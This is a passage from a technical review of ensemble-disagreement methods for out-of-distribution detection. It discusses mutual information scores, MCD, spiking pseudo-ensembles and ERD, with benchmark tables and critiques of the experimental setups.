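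Neither 2022 study is enough to decide between the two, because neither varied the members' diversity while holding everything else fixed. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, came close to doing so by regrouping the same 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kirsch treated them first as 24 members, then as 12 members that each averaged two networks, and so on down to two members that each averaged twelve. Averages over many networks resemble one another, so as the groups grew, the mutual information between members on the OOD images (photographs of house numbers) shrank toward 0, while the AUROC declined slowly.

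The total mutual information of the 24 networks equals the mutual information between groups plus the average mutual information within groups, and grouping discards the within-group part. The experiment therefore supports the claim that members can be too alike, although the loss was modest.

Kirsch suspects that large networks average over many internal parts in a similar way, which would make ensembles of large networks less diverse. In a test on handwritten digits, wider networks did disagree less on both ID and OOD images, but their AUROC rose slightly, so disagreeing less didn't make the two groups harder to separate.

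*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) adds some evidence that more diversity can help. It describes satellite-image networks that each have several output layers, which act as the ensemble members. For one architecture, training these layers to disagree raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points on four OOD datasets, and the resulting network beat an ordinary deep ensemble of five models on all four. For a second architecture, the gains were 0.4 to 1.3 points, enough to match or slightly exceed the deep ensemble.

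Li and colleagues argue that disagreement is flawed in principle as a way to detect OOD inputs. As the ID data grow, fewer models remain compatible with them, and in the limit only one is left, so there can be no disagreement. Novel classes would still exist, so being OOD can't be the same as causing disagreement. This is sound as a point about definitions, but it applies to real ensembles only if enough ID data would determine a model's answers on every input. Flexible networks may still disagree on inputs unlike any they were trained on, however many ID images the training set contains.

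### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Part of the problem could be the choice of disagreement measure. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared mutual information with the variance that Abe and colleagues used and with a measure based only on which class each member ranks first. Mutual information worked best for OOD detection. The label-based measure ignores differences in confidence, so it treats two members that give the same class 51% and 99% as fully agreeing.

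*Logit Disagreement* (2025) proposes measuring how much members' largest logits (the raw outputs before softmax) differ. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on, so mutual information, computed from the softmax outputs, can't use it. The method was proposed for Bayesian neural networks, whose members are random draws from a distribution over weights, and it isn't clear how much it would help ordinary deep ensembles.

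Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2022 results most directly in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark. They also used ResNet-50, but trained it on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes instead of 200, and took their far OOD images from iNaturalist and a texture collection. When they scored each method by its epistemic uncertainty, the deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network, whereas Xia and Bouganis had found the reverse on iNaturalist. The number of classes may matter. A single network also has no disagreement to measure, so the comparison depends on which score is used for it instead.

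Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained network have much more in common than members that start from random weights. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) built a deep ensemble of four members from DINO, a network pretrained on unlabeled photographs. They trained the members on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data.

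| Deep ensemble of four DINO networks | Mean on ID | Mean on OOD | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.451 | 1.247 | 2.8 | 0.819 |
| Mutual information | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 | 0.825 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the members' average entropy, which rose from 0.341 to 0.893, a factor of 2.6. Disagreement, measured by mutual information, therefore grew somewhat faster than the members' own uncertainty. Mutual information was also a marginally better score than total entropy, whereas on ImageNet-200 it had been worse. The difference was only 0.006 in a single run, which is weak evidence.

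Turkoglu and colleagues also tested their own method, whose members share most of their weights. Its mean mutual information was only 0.007 on ID images and 0.026 on OOD images, less than a tenth of the deep ensemble's, yet mutual information still gave an AUROC of 0.827. Here too, the separation between ID and OOD scores mattered more than their level. For this ensemble, however, total entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.839.

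The pretraining photographs may well have included objects like those in CIFAR-10. If so, the networks had already been trained on objects like those in the OOD classes, even though the final training stage left those classes out. The same doubt applies to any test of pretrained members, including deep ensembles built on a frozen network.

Deep ensembles are also strong detectors when the score isn't disagreement alone. On CIFAR-10, *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.911 on near OOD and 0.946 on far OOD for an ensemble of five networks, against 0.886 and 0.925 for a refined energy score from a single network. Quint also made a 20-member ensemble by perturbing one network pretrained for ImageNet. The entropy of its average prediction gave an AUROC of 0.765 on near OOD and 0.879 on far OOD. A detector that measured how far an image's features were from those of the training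 images did better, at 0.788 and 0.926, and needed only the original network. Ensembles of pretrained networks should therefore be compared with detectors that use the features directly, which take much less compute.

### Disagreement about what happens next

Ensemble disagreement has also had middling results outside image classification. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors that monitor a reinforcement learning agent, a program that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. A third of the way into each test flight, the researchers introduced one of nine faults, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control or a change in how far the craft moved at each step.

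The ensemble-disagreement detector used several models to predict the craft's next state from its current state and the agent's action. Each model trained on its own random resample of normal flights, and the score was the variance of their predictions. The detector ranked fourth of eight on both AUROC and FPR@95. The table shows results for the top four, averaged over the nine faults. The delay is the number of steps between the fault and the first alarm, with a maximum of 334.

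| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 132 |

PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) is also an ensemble that predicts the next state, but it doesn't use disagreement. It measures how far the actual next state is from the closest of its members' predictions. This probably explains much of its advantage. If a fault changes how the craft responds while its state and the chosen action still look normal, all the models can make the same wrong prediction, so their disagreement stays low even though their error is large.

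PEDM was slow to raise an alarm because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at its highest score on held-out normal flights. Ensemble disagreement raised an alarm sooner but was worse at separating faulty flights from normal ones. The disagreement score also tended to rise during normal flights, so the researchers compared each faulty flight with a normal one at the same time step.

These results come from one simulated task and one trained agent, and Mittag and colleagues present them mainly as a demonstration of the benchmark. PEDM's approach also has no direct equivalent for image classifiers, which usually don't receive the correct label soon after making a prediction.

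## Ensembles whose members share one network

Five separate networks need about five times as much computation as one. A design that needs less computation attaches several output layers to one shared network, which processes each image once, and treats each output layer as a member. But every member receives the same features, so if these don't separate dogs from cats, as in the earlier example, no disagreement score can.

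Output layers trained on the same features and labels also tend to become similar. The two methods below are meant to prevent this with a loss that rewards disagreement on chosen images.

### Maximum classifier discrepancy

Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), the method of Yu and Aizawa, starts from the two classifiers on one shared network described earlier. It widens the difference between their outputs using an unlabeled set that may mix ID and OOD images. Training has two stages:

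1. The shared network and both classifiers learn from labeled ID images until training converges.
2. Fine-tuning then runs for ten more epochs (passes through the data), alternating between two steps. Step A repeats the ordinary training on labeled images. Step B adds a second loss, computed on unlabeled images, that rewards a difference between the classifiers.

For one image, the discrepancy is the difference between the entropies of the two predictions:

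$$d(x)=H(p_1(x))-H(p_2(x))$$

It is largest when the first classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the classes and the second puts all its probability on one class. The loss in step B is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}+\max\Big(m-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}d(x),\;0\Big),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}$ is the usual classification loss of both classifiers on labeled images, $U$ is the unlabeled set and $m=1.2$ is a margin. Once the average discrepancy exceeds the margin, the second term is zero and has no further effect. Yu and Aizawa included the margin to prevent overfitting.

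At test time, MCD scores an image by the L1 distance between the two predictions, $\sum_c|p_1(c)-p_2(c)|$, which is twice the total variation distance. With ten classes, a uniform prediction and one that puts all its probability on a single class are 1.8 apart, out of a possible 2.

The training loss rewards the two classifiers only for differing in confidence, whereas the test score also detects confident answers that contradict each other. If one classifier labels a shoe "2" and the other labels it "7" with equally high confidence, the test score (their L1 distance) is close to 2, but the discrepancy in the training loss is 0 because their entropies are equal.

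### What the margin requires

With $K$ classes, the discrepancy of one image can't exceed $\ln K$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes. Suppose there are ten classes and half of the unlabeled set is OOD. If the discrepancy is zero on every ID image, the average over the set is at most 1.15, which is below the margin. Even if every OOD image is at the maximum, the ID images must average at least 0.10 for the second term to reach zero. If the OOD images average 1.8, the ID images must average at least 0.6.

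With $K$ classes, OOD images can satisfy the margin alone only if they make up at least $1.2/\ln K$ of the unlabeled set, which is 75% for five classes, 52% for ten and 26% for a hundred. Below the margin, raising the discrepancy of an unlabeled image lowers the loss by the same amount whether the image is ID or OOD. Only the classification loss on labeled images keeps the discrepancy low on ID images.

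Yu and Aizawa varied the unlabeled set, and their results show the effect of the margin. They used CIFAR-100 as ID and cropped TinyImageNet photographs as OOD, and measured discrepancy and detection error on the full test set. Detection error is the average of the fraction of ID images flagged and the fraction of OOD images missed, at the best threshold. The second column of the table follows from the margin and the maximum value, $\ln 100$ (about 4.61).

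| ID / OOD images in the unlabeled set | Least ID discrepancy that meets the margin | Measured ID discrepancy | Measured OOD discrepancy | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.68 | 1.5% |
| 9,000 / 9,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.08 | 0.7% |
| 9,000 / 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 4.03 | 0.3% |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 3.93 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 / 500 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 3.40 | 3.8% |

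When there were too few OOD images to satisfy the margin, the discrepancy on ID images rose enough to meet it. The averages in the last three rows, weighted by the number of images, are 1.24, 1.34 and 1.20, all at or just above the margin.

The extra ID discrepancy did little harm by itself. With 1,000 OOD images in the unlabeled set, increasing the number of ID images from 1,000 to 9,000 raised ID discrepancy from 0.05 to 1.05, but OOD discrepancy rose even more and detection error fell slightly. The gap between ID and OOD discrepancy again mattered more than the level of either. Error was highest with only 500 OOD images, where the gap was narrowest, though the classifiers also had fewer OOD images to learn from.

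### From near-perfect scores to a harder test

With CIFAR-100 as ID and resized TinyImageNet photographs as OOD, MCD reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.907 for ODIN. On CIFAR-10, where meeting the margin requires some discrepancy on ID images, its AUROC was still at least 0.996 against every OOD dataset. Fine-tuning lowered classification accuracy by about 5%, so Yu and Aizawa suggest keeping the original classifier for labeling ID images.

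The experiment's setup made detection easier than it would be in practice. The unlabeled set consisted of the test images, so the network had already trained on the images it was supposed to detect. Yu and Aizawa also set aside 1,000 images from each dataset, labeled as ID or OOD, for tuning and for deciding when to stop training.

The resized photographs were also easy to recognize because, as *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out, resizing had left unintended artifacts in them. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) tested a detector that models only the color values of individual pixels. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it reached an average precision (precision averaged over thresholds) of 99% on resized TinyImageNet. When one CIFAR-10 class served as the novel one, average precision was only 11%, about what guessing would give if one test image in ten were novel.

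Țifrea and colleagues retested MCD with its default settings. Half of the unlabeled set was OOD, and they evaluated MCD on images outside that set. The table compares MCD with their ordinary deep ensemble of five networks, scored by entropy. SVHN is a collection of photos of house numbers.

| ID | OOD | MCD: AUROC | MCD: TNR@95 | Deep ensemble: AUROC | Deep ensemble: TNR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
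| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| SVHN[0:4] | SVHN[5:9] | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR10[0:4] | CIFAR10[5:9] | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR100[0:49] | CIFAR100[50:99] | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

MCD outperformed the deep ensemble on far out-of-distribution data but did worse on all three splits of a single dataset. When CIFAR10 classes 0 to 4 were in-distribution and classes 5 to 9 were novel, detecting 95% of the novel images with MCD meant also flagging 75% of the in-distribution images.

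Țifrea and colleagues found that MCD failed here because its two classifiers disagreed too little on OOD images, even though the researchers had used OOD data to choose when to stop training. From the margin alone, one would expect the problem to be too much disagreement on ID images. With five known classes, the maximum discrepancy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, and meeting the default margin would take an average ID discrepancy of at least 0.79, about half the maximum.

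The loss therefore favored far more disagreement than training produced, plausibly because its terms for labeled and unlabeled images conflict. The classification loss makes both classifiers confident on labeled cats, and if dogs have similar features, both become confident on dogs as well. House numbers share few features with cats, so the conflict is weaker for them.

The retest doesn't show that sharing a network caused MCD's weaker result, because MCD also differs from the deep ensemble in its loss, architecture and number of members. ERD uses separate networks and did better on the same split, but its training objective is different too. A direct test would train two separate networks with MCD's loss and compare them with the shared version.

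MCD may also depend on the particular OOD images in its unlabeled set. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) retested it with TinyImageNet as the unlabeled set and reported an AUROC of 0.84 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for CIFAR-100. The paper attributes these results to MCD overfitting the OOD images used in training and generalizing poorly to others. Yu and Aizawa had found good transfer from TinyImageNet to photographs of scenes, with a detection error of 0.5%, but the images in both sets were crops.

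### Several output layers on a spiking network

The satellite-image study mentioned earlier, Anumasa and colleagues' *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, also uses a shared network but needs no unlabeled set. Its networks consist of spiking neurons, which send one another brief pulses instead of continuous values. On suitable hardware, such networks can save energy, which matters on a satellite or drone.

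A spiking neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential. At each time step, part of the old total leaks away and the neuron adds its new weighted input:

$$u[t]=\beta\,u[t-1]+\sum_j w_j x_j[t]$$

Here $x_j[t]$ is 1 if input neuron $j$ has just sent a pulse and 0 otherwise. When the potential $u$ exceeds a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and $u$ resets to zero. For example, suppose $\beta=0.5$, the threshold is 1 and the weighted input is 0.8 at every step. After the first step the potential is 0.8, which is below the threshold. At the second step it reaches 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the neuron sends a pulse. Anumasa and colleagues present each image for two steps and average the outputs.

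One pseudo-ensemble consists of five small output networks, or heads, attached to a frozen backbone, which is a fully trained network with its output layer removed. It makes five predictions from one pass through the backbone. The backbone has about 12.5 million weights and each head about 0.1 million, so the five heads increase the number of weights by only 4%.

Heads trained only to classify can end up making similar predictions even if they start from different random weights. Anumasa and colleagues call this diversity collapse. To counter it, they looked for altered training images on which separately trained networks naturally disagree. In a deep ensemble of five, mutual information averaged 0.02 on unaltered images, 0.03 on images rotated by 90 degrees and 0.29 on heavily blurred ones. Random noise also produced strong disagreement, but blurring preserves the broad layout of the scene.

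During training of the heads, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. Unblurred images contribute only to the classification loss, and blurred ones only to a disagreement term:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda\,\underset{\text{blurred }x}{\text{mean}}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_k(x)\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big),\qquad \lambda=0.3$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a head's prediction is from the average prediction. Its average over the heads is the mutual information used earlier as a disagreement score. Unlike MCD's loss, this loss rewards the heads most when they are confident in different classes, and it never rewards disagreement on an unaltered ID image. However, it trains the heads to disagree on blurred images of known classes, which would count as a source of false alarms under the convention that defines OOD by class.

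### What the disagreement term changed

Anumasa and colleagues used EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes, as ID data. Their OOD data were UCM and AID, two other collections of overhead images. The next table gives results for Spikformer, a spiking network that uses the attention mechanism of transformer models. The score is the entropy of the average prediction. The last two columns give what the paper calls FPR@95, the share of OOD images missed at a false positive rate of 5%.

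| Spikformer ensemble | ID accuracy | UCM images missed | AID images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 97.58% | 41.41% | 40.29% |
| One backbone, five heads trained to disagree | 97.56% | 22.72% | 21.85% |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 98.44% | 21.29% | 19.28% |
| Three backbones, five ordinary heads on each | 98.40% | 20.16% | 17.49% |
| Three backbones, five heads trained to disagree on each | 98.30% | 12.59% | 11.21% |

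The last two rows use the same frozen backbones and the same kind of heads, so the difference between them nearly isolates the effect of the disagreement term. At a false positive rate of 5%, the term raised power from about 80% to 87% on UCM and from 83% to 89% on AID, while ID accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A single backbone with five such heads nearly matched five complete networks, so ensemble members can share most of their weights and still detect well.

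The gain was much smaller for ResNet19-SNN, a spiking version of a standard convolutional network. Its share of missed images fell from 32.9% to 30.4% on UCM and from 30.4% to 29.2% on AID, and its ID accuracy stayed at 98.5%.

Mutual information gave less consistent results. For the three Spikformer backbones, the disagreement term cut the share of UCM images missed from 33.8% to 25.8%, but this was still twice the share missed with entropy and more than the 22.4% missed by the deep ensemble. For ResNet19-SNN, the share missed rose from 36.0% to 39.5% on Global-Near, a set of satellite images whose classes overlap in meaning with EuroSAT's. AUROC improved slightly there, so the term had improved the overall ranking of images but not the separation near the threshold.

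Anumasa and colleagues also varied the weight $\lambda$ of the disagreement term from 0.1 to 0.5. With five heads on one ResNet19-SNN backbone, the share of UCM images missed stayed between 35.1% and 36.0%, while the standard deviation across backbones was three to five percentage points. The weight therefore made no measurable difference within this range, and no value tested clearly gave too little or too much disagreement. The test didn't include Spikformer, for which the disagreement term had made the most difference.

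The quality of the shared features may explain some of the difference between architectures. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports that penalizing similar outputs restored diversity whichever pretrained network the members shared, but improved AUROC only when the shared features were strong.

### How alike separate networks are

Separate networks may have less of an advantage here than their different weights suggest. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the features that pairs of networks compute just before their output layers. They used a few training images to fit a linear transformation (with an offset) from one network's features to the other's, and applied it to test images. They then matched the two sets of features so that the total distance between them was as small as possible, and measured how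 strongly each image was matched with itself. The resulting self-coupling index is near 1 if the features are interchangeable after the transformation and near 0 if they aren't.

Two ResNet-18 networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 from different random weights had an index of 0.86. On ImageNet, two ResNet-50 networks had an index of 0.72. If one network's features are nearly a linear transformation of another's, an output layer on the first can nearly reproduce any linear output layer on the second, so sharing a backbone loses little diversity. The Spikformer results suggest it still loses some, because going from one backbone to three cut the share of UCM images missed from 22.7% to 12.6%.

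Changing the training objective affected the index much more. Xu and colleagues used ordinary classification and two other objectives, SimCLR and SupCon. SimCLR learns without labels to give two altered versions of an image similar features, while SupCon uses labels to give images of the same class similar features. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different objectives had an index of only 0.09 to 0.21. A multi-comprehension ensemble combines one network trained with each objective.

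The next table compares ensembles of three networks. Xu and colleagues detected OOD images by averaging the networks' features and measuring the distance to nearby training images. The third column shows the average result over five OOD datasets, including house numbers and textures, and the last shows the result with CIFAR-100 as near OOD.

| Training of the three networks | Self-coupling index | AUROC, five datasets | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
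|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.868 | 0.946 | 0.892 |
| Classification, each on its own 80% of the data | 0.834 | 0.855 | not reported |
| SimCLR | 0.841 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| SupCon | 0.835 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| One of each objective | 0.134 | 0.987 | 0.945 |

The first four ensembles score almost the same on this index, yet their AUROC on the five datasets ranges from 0.855 to 0.981. The training objective and the amount of training data clearly matter apart from diversity. A single SupCon network scored 0.979, so most of the mixed ensemble's lead over the classification ensemble could come from including a SupCon network.

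The near-OOD results are better evidence for diversity. A single SupCon network had an AUROC of 0.926 on CIFAR-100, and an ensemble of three had 0.925. Replacing two of the three with individually weaker networks raised the AUROC to 0.945. The detector averages features and doesn't measure disagreement, so this gain supports combining different networks but doesn't show that a disagreement score would also benefit.

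## Early stopping to confine disagreement to novel inputs

ERD also learns from an unlabeled set that mixes ID and OOD images, but it uses arbitrary labels instead of a loss term that rewards disagreement. Țifrea and colleagues train each member, a separate network, to give all the unlabeled images one label, and they choose a different label for each member. They stop training before the networks learn these labels on the ID images.

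In their hospital example, the unlabeled set is one week's X-rays. At the end of the week, the hospital fine-tunes the ensemble on these images and passes the flagged ones to its doctors. The doctors' labels then go into the training data for both the diagnostic classifier and the detector.

### One false label per member

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one classifier on the labeled ID images. A hospital with automated diagnosis already has one.
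2. Choose a different known class for each member as its false label.
3. For each member, copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on the labeled images, with their correct labels, together with the whole unlabeled set, with the false label.
4. Measure accuracy on held-out labeled ID images, the validation set, as training proceeds, and keep the version with the highest accuracy.

If this works perfectly, every member predicts the true class of an ID image, and the pairwise disagreement score is 0. On a novel image, each member predicts its own false label, and the score is 1.

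The next table shows one member's training data when CIFAR-10 classes 0 to 4 are ID, classes 5 to 9 are novel and the false label is "cat". The counts for unlabeled ID images assume an even split between classes.

| Images | Number | Label during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer | 20,000 | Correct |
| Unlabeled cats | 500 | "Cat", which happens to be right |
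| Unlabeled airplanes, automobiles, birds and deer | 2,000 | "Cat", which is wrong |
| Unlabeled dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks | 2,500 | "Cat", though no known class is right |

The aim is a network that predicts "cat" for the last group but not for the third. Giving the whole set one label helps, because "images of this kind are cats" is a rule that also applies to new dogs and frogs. *Something for (almost) nothing* (2023) uses unlabeled data to improve calibration, and it instead labels each image at random, with a different label for each member. A network can only memorize such labels. The paper's theorem assumes that every member fits all of its labels, in which case the members also disagree on every unlabeled ID image.

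ERD usually has three members, each a small 20-layer network that trains for up to ten epochs. The members can train in parallel because their losses are independent. The whole process takes about five minutes on two GPUs.

### Why networks learn the false label on novel images first

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang explain why in *Novel disease detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, a shorter paper on the same method. An unlabeled deer resembles the 4,000 correctly labeled deer, so the network can predict "cat" for it only by bending its decision boundary around that one image. The unlabeled frogs have no correctly labeled frogs near them, so a much simpler boundary puts them all on the "cat" side.

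Earlier research had found that networks often fit wrong labels late in training. In ERD, an unlabeled deer image that is given the label "cat" is a training example with a wrong label.

In a test with house-number digits 0 to 4 as ID and 5 to 9 as novel, the learning curves show that the network learned the false label on the novel digits first and reached high accuracy on that label for the ID digits only much later. Țifrea and colleagues stopped training after seven epochs, when validation accuracy started to fall. They found the same order on the other datasets.

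Validation accuracy is a useful signal for when to stop training because a network that starts to label unlabeled deer as cats will also label some validation deer as cats. Measuring it requires no labeled OOD images, whereas Yu and Aizawa used some labeled OOD images to decide when to stop training MCD. High validation accuracy also limits false alarms, since accurate members can't give different labels to many ID images.

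The rule assumes that memorizing false labels lowers accuracy on new ID images, which is usually but not always true. *United We Stand* (2023), a paper on ensembles that learn from noisy labels, reports that test accuracy sometimes improves late in training, though it often remains below its earlier level. If accuracy rose above that level, ERD's rule would select a version that had memorized many of the false labels.

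Other ways of restraining a network, such as a penalty on large weights, might also work. Țifrea and colleagues prefer early stopping because one training run produces all the versions to choose from, while a penalty needs a separate run for each strength.

### What happens when training continues

If training continued until each member had learned all its labels, the unlabeled ID images would get the same disagreement scores as novel ones. Members with the false labels "airplane", "bird" and "cat" would each predict their own label for an unlabeled deer, giving it a disagreement score of 1. Every novel image in the batch would also score 1, so the AUROC on the batch would be 0.5.

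The effect on new ID images would probably be smaller. As a crude model, suppose each member copies the label of the most similar training image. For a new deer, that image is an unlabeled deer about 11% of the time (500 in 4,500), and the three members disagree only in those cases. The same overtrained ensemble would therefore flag all the ID images in the batch but only about 11% of new ones. Overtraining would do more harm to a hospital searching X-rays it has already collected for novel cases than to one that only screens future patients.

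With early stopping, ERD did about equally well on the batch and on new images. In tests by Țifrea and colleagues, a five-member ensemble had an AUROC of 0.93 on both for split CIFAR-10. On split CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.82 on new images and 0.80 on the batch, and TNR@95 was 0.44 and 0.36, respectively. That difference would be consistent with some memorization of the batch, but on split SVHN, ERD did slightly better on the batch.

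The scores after each epoch show why the right stopping time depends on the OOD data. On far OOD images, disagreement usually peaked after one epoch, so further training could help little and could make results worse.

The networks took longer to learn the false label on near OOD images. With split CIFAR-10, validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 8, before the networks had learned the false label on all the novel images. No stopping time completely avoids both errors, because stopping then leaves some novel images with too little disagreement, while continuing raises disagreement on ID images.

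Suppose the three members receive a photograph of a dog. If each predicts its own false label with certainty, the labels are "airplane", "bird" and "cat", and the score is 1. If the first member still labels dogs as cats, the labels are "cat", "bird" and "cat". Two of the three pairs differ, so the score falls to 0.67. If the second also labels dogs as cats, all three agree and the detector misses the dog.

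Țifrea and colleagues stop each member separately, choosing by validation accuracy, so the final ensemble may combine versions from different epochs. They argue that this ensemble must detect novel images at least as well as the best ensemble from any single epoch, because they choose from a larger set. This doesn't follow, because the most accurate members don't necessarily best separate ID from novel images.

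Their evidence that longer training hurts is mainly plots of the score distributions over ten epochs. The plots show ID disagreement rising, but comparing AUROC at different stopping times would measure the benefit of early stopping more directly.

### A theorem for a two-layer network

Țifrea and colleagues also prove that, for a simple network and well-separated data, a suitable stopping time exists. They apply a 2020 theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak on training with wrong labels. The network is

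$$f(x)=v^{\top}\phi(Wx),$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth activation function. The first-layer weights $W$ start at random values and learn by gradient descent on the squared error, while the output weights $v$ stay fixed. The network must also be wide enough.

The training data, including the unlabeled images with their false label, must satisfy several conditions:

- The inputs form $N$ clusters of similar size, and each input lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its cluster's center.
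- The centers of clusters with different labels are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.
- At most a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in any cluster are wrong.
- Novel inputs lie only in clusters whose main label is the false label $c$.

If $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ are small enough, then with high probability the network predicts the main label of each cluster after

$$T\propto\frac{\lVert C\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$$

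steps. Here $C$ is the matrix of cluster centers and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how well the network can tell them apart, so $T$ grows as the clusters become harder to separate.

At that point, the network predicts "deer" for every deer, including those labeled "cat", because most images in their cluster have the right label. It predicts "cat" for every frog, because all the frogs have that label. It makes the same predictions for any new input within $\varepsilon$ of a cluster center, so an ensemble tuned on one batch can detect similar novel inputs later.

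The limit on wrong labels is $\rho\le\delta/8$ with $\delta\le 2/(|\mathcal Y|-1)$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of known classes. Together these give

$$\rho\le\frac{1}{4(|\mathcal Y|-1)}.$$

With five classes, at most 6.25% of the labels in a cluster may be wrong. In the split CIFAR-10 experiment, each class other than $c$ has about 4,000 images with correct labels and 500 with the false label, so about 11% of its labels are wrong. Dividing a class into smaller clusters wouldn't help, because at least one cluster would still have about 11% or more wrong labels.

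| ID data | Known classes | Wrong labels allowed | Wrong labels in each affected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10[0:4] | 5 | 6.25% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.8% | 11% |
| CIFAR100[0:49] | 50 | 0.5% | 11% |

The theorem therefore illustrates how ERD could work but doesn't cover these experiments. Its condition is stricter than necessary, since ERD separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers almost perfectly with four times as many wrong labels as the theorem allows. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee better detection either. Another test used a smaller batch of 500 ID and 500 novel images, which lowers the share of wrong labels on split CIFAR-10 to about 2.4%. The AUROC on this batch was 0.87, versus 0.93 for the larger one, probably because there were fewer novel images to learn from.

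The condition on novel inputs may matter more for near OOD. If dogs fell in the same cluster as cats, a member trained with the false label "airplane" would treat the dogs as mislabeled cats. By the theorem's logic, it and the other members would then all predict "cat" for the dogs, so their disagreement would be 0.

The theorem also assumes random initial weights, whereas ERD starts from a trained classifier. Țifrea and colleagues do not calculate $T$ for real images, so they still use validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

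### Results with half the classes held out

In the main experiments, Țifrea and colleagues compared three-member ERD ensembles with ordinary deep ensembles of five networks. They tested both on new images, half of which were OOD and came from the same distribution as the OOD images in the unlabeled set. Each cell gives AUROC and TNR@95.

| ID | OOD | ERD | Binary classifier | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
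| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.48 |
| SVHN[0:4] | SVHN[5:9] | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.69 |
| CIFAR10[0:4] | CIFAR10[5:9] | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.80 / 0.39 |
| CIFAR100[0:49] | CIFAR100[50:99] | 0.81 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.35 |

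ERD did better than the deep ensemble in every test. When set to catch 95% of novel images on split CIFAR-10, ERD wrongly flagged 43% of ID images and the deep ensemble flagged 61%. The gap was smaller on split CIFAR-100, where the rates were 59% and 65%.

The deep ensemble, however, was trained without the unlabeled set, so these gains reflect both the extra data and how ERD uses it. The binary classifier in the table is a fairer comparison because it uses the same unlabeled set. It learns to distinguish the training images from the unlabeled ones, also with early stopping. If all the useful information lay in the unlabeled set, this classifier might do as well as ERD without an ensemble.

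The binary classifier did as well as ERD on far OOD images. On the three splits of a single dataset, it trailed ERD, and on two of them it was also worse than the deep ensemble, probably because it ignores the class labels. ERD's members are trained on thousands of images labeled "deer", which an unlabeled deer resembles, while the binary classifier is trained with those images labeled only as part of the training set.

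The related method nnPU also learns to separate labeled from unlabeled data, but it requires the OOD share of the unlabeled set as an input. Given the true share, it matched ERD on split SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.95, but it reached only 0.61 on split CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on split CIFAR-100.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of ERD's class labels from the effect of using several networks. An experiment could separate them by training a single classifier with one extra class for all the unlabeled images. That classifier would learn the known classes without using disagreement between networks.

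Ensemble size made only a modest difference to ERD. On split CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.89 with two members and 0.93 with five. ERD++, a variant that starts from random weights and trains for 100 epochs, raised the three-member AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94. Starting ERD from a trained classifier therefore saves time but isn't the reason it outperforms the binary classifier.

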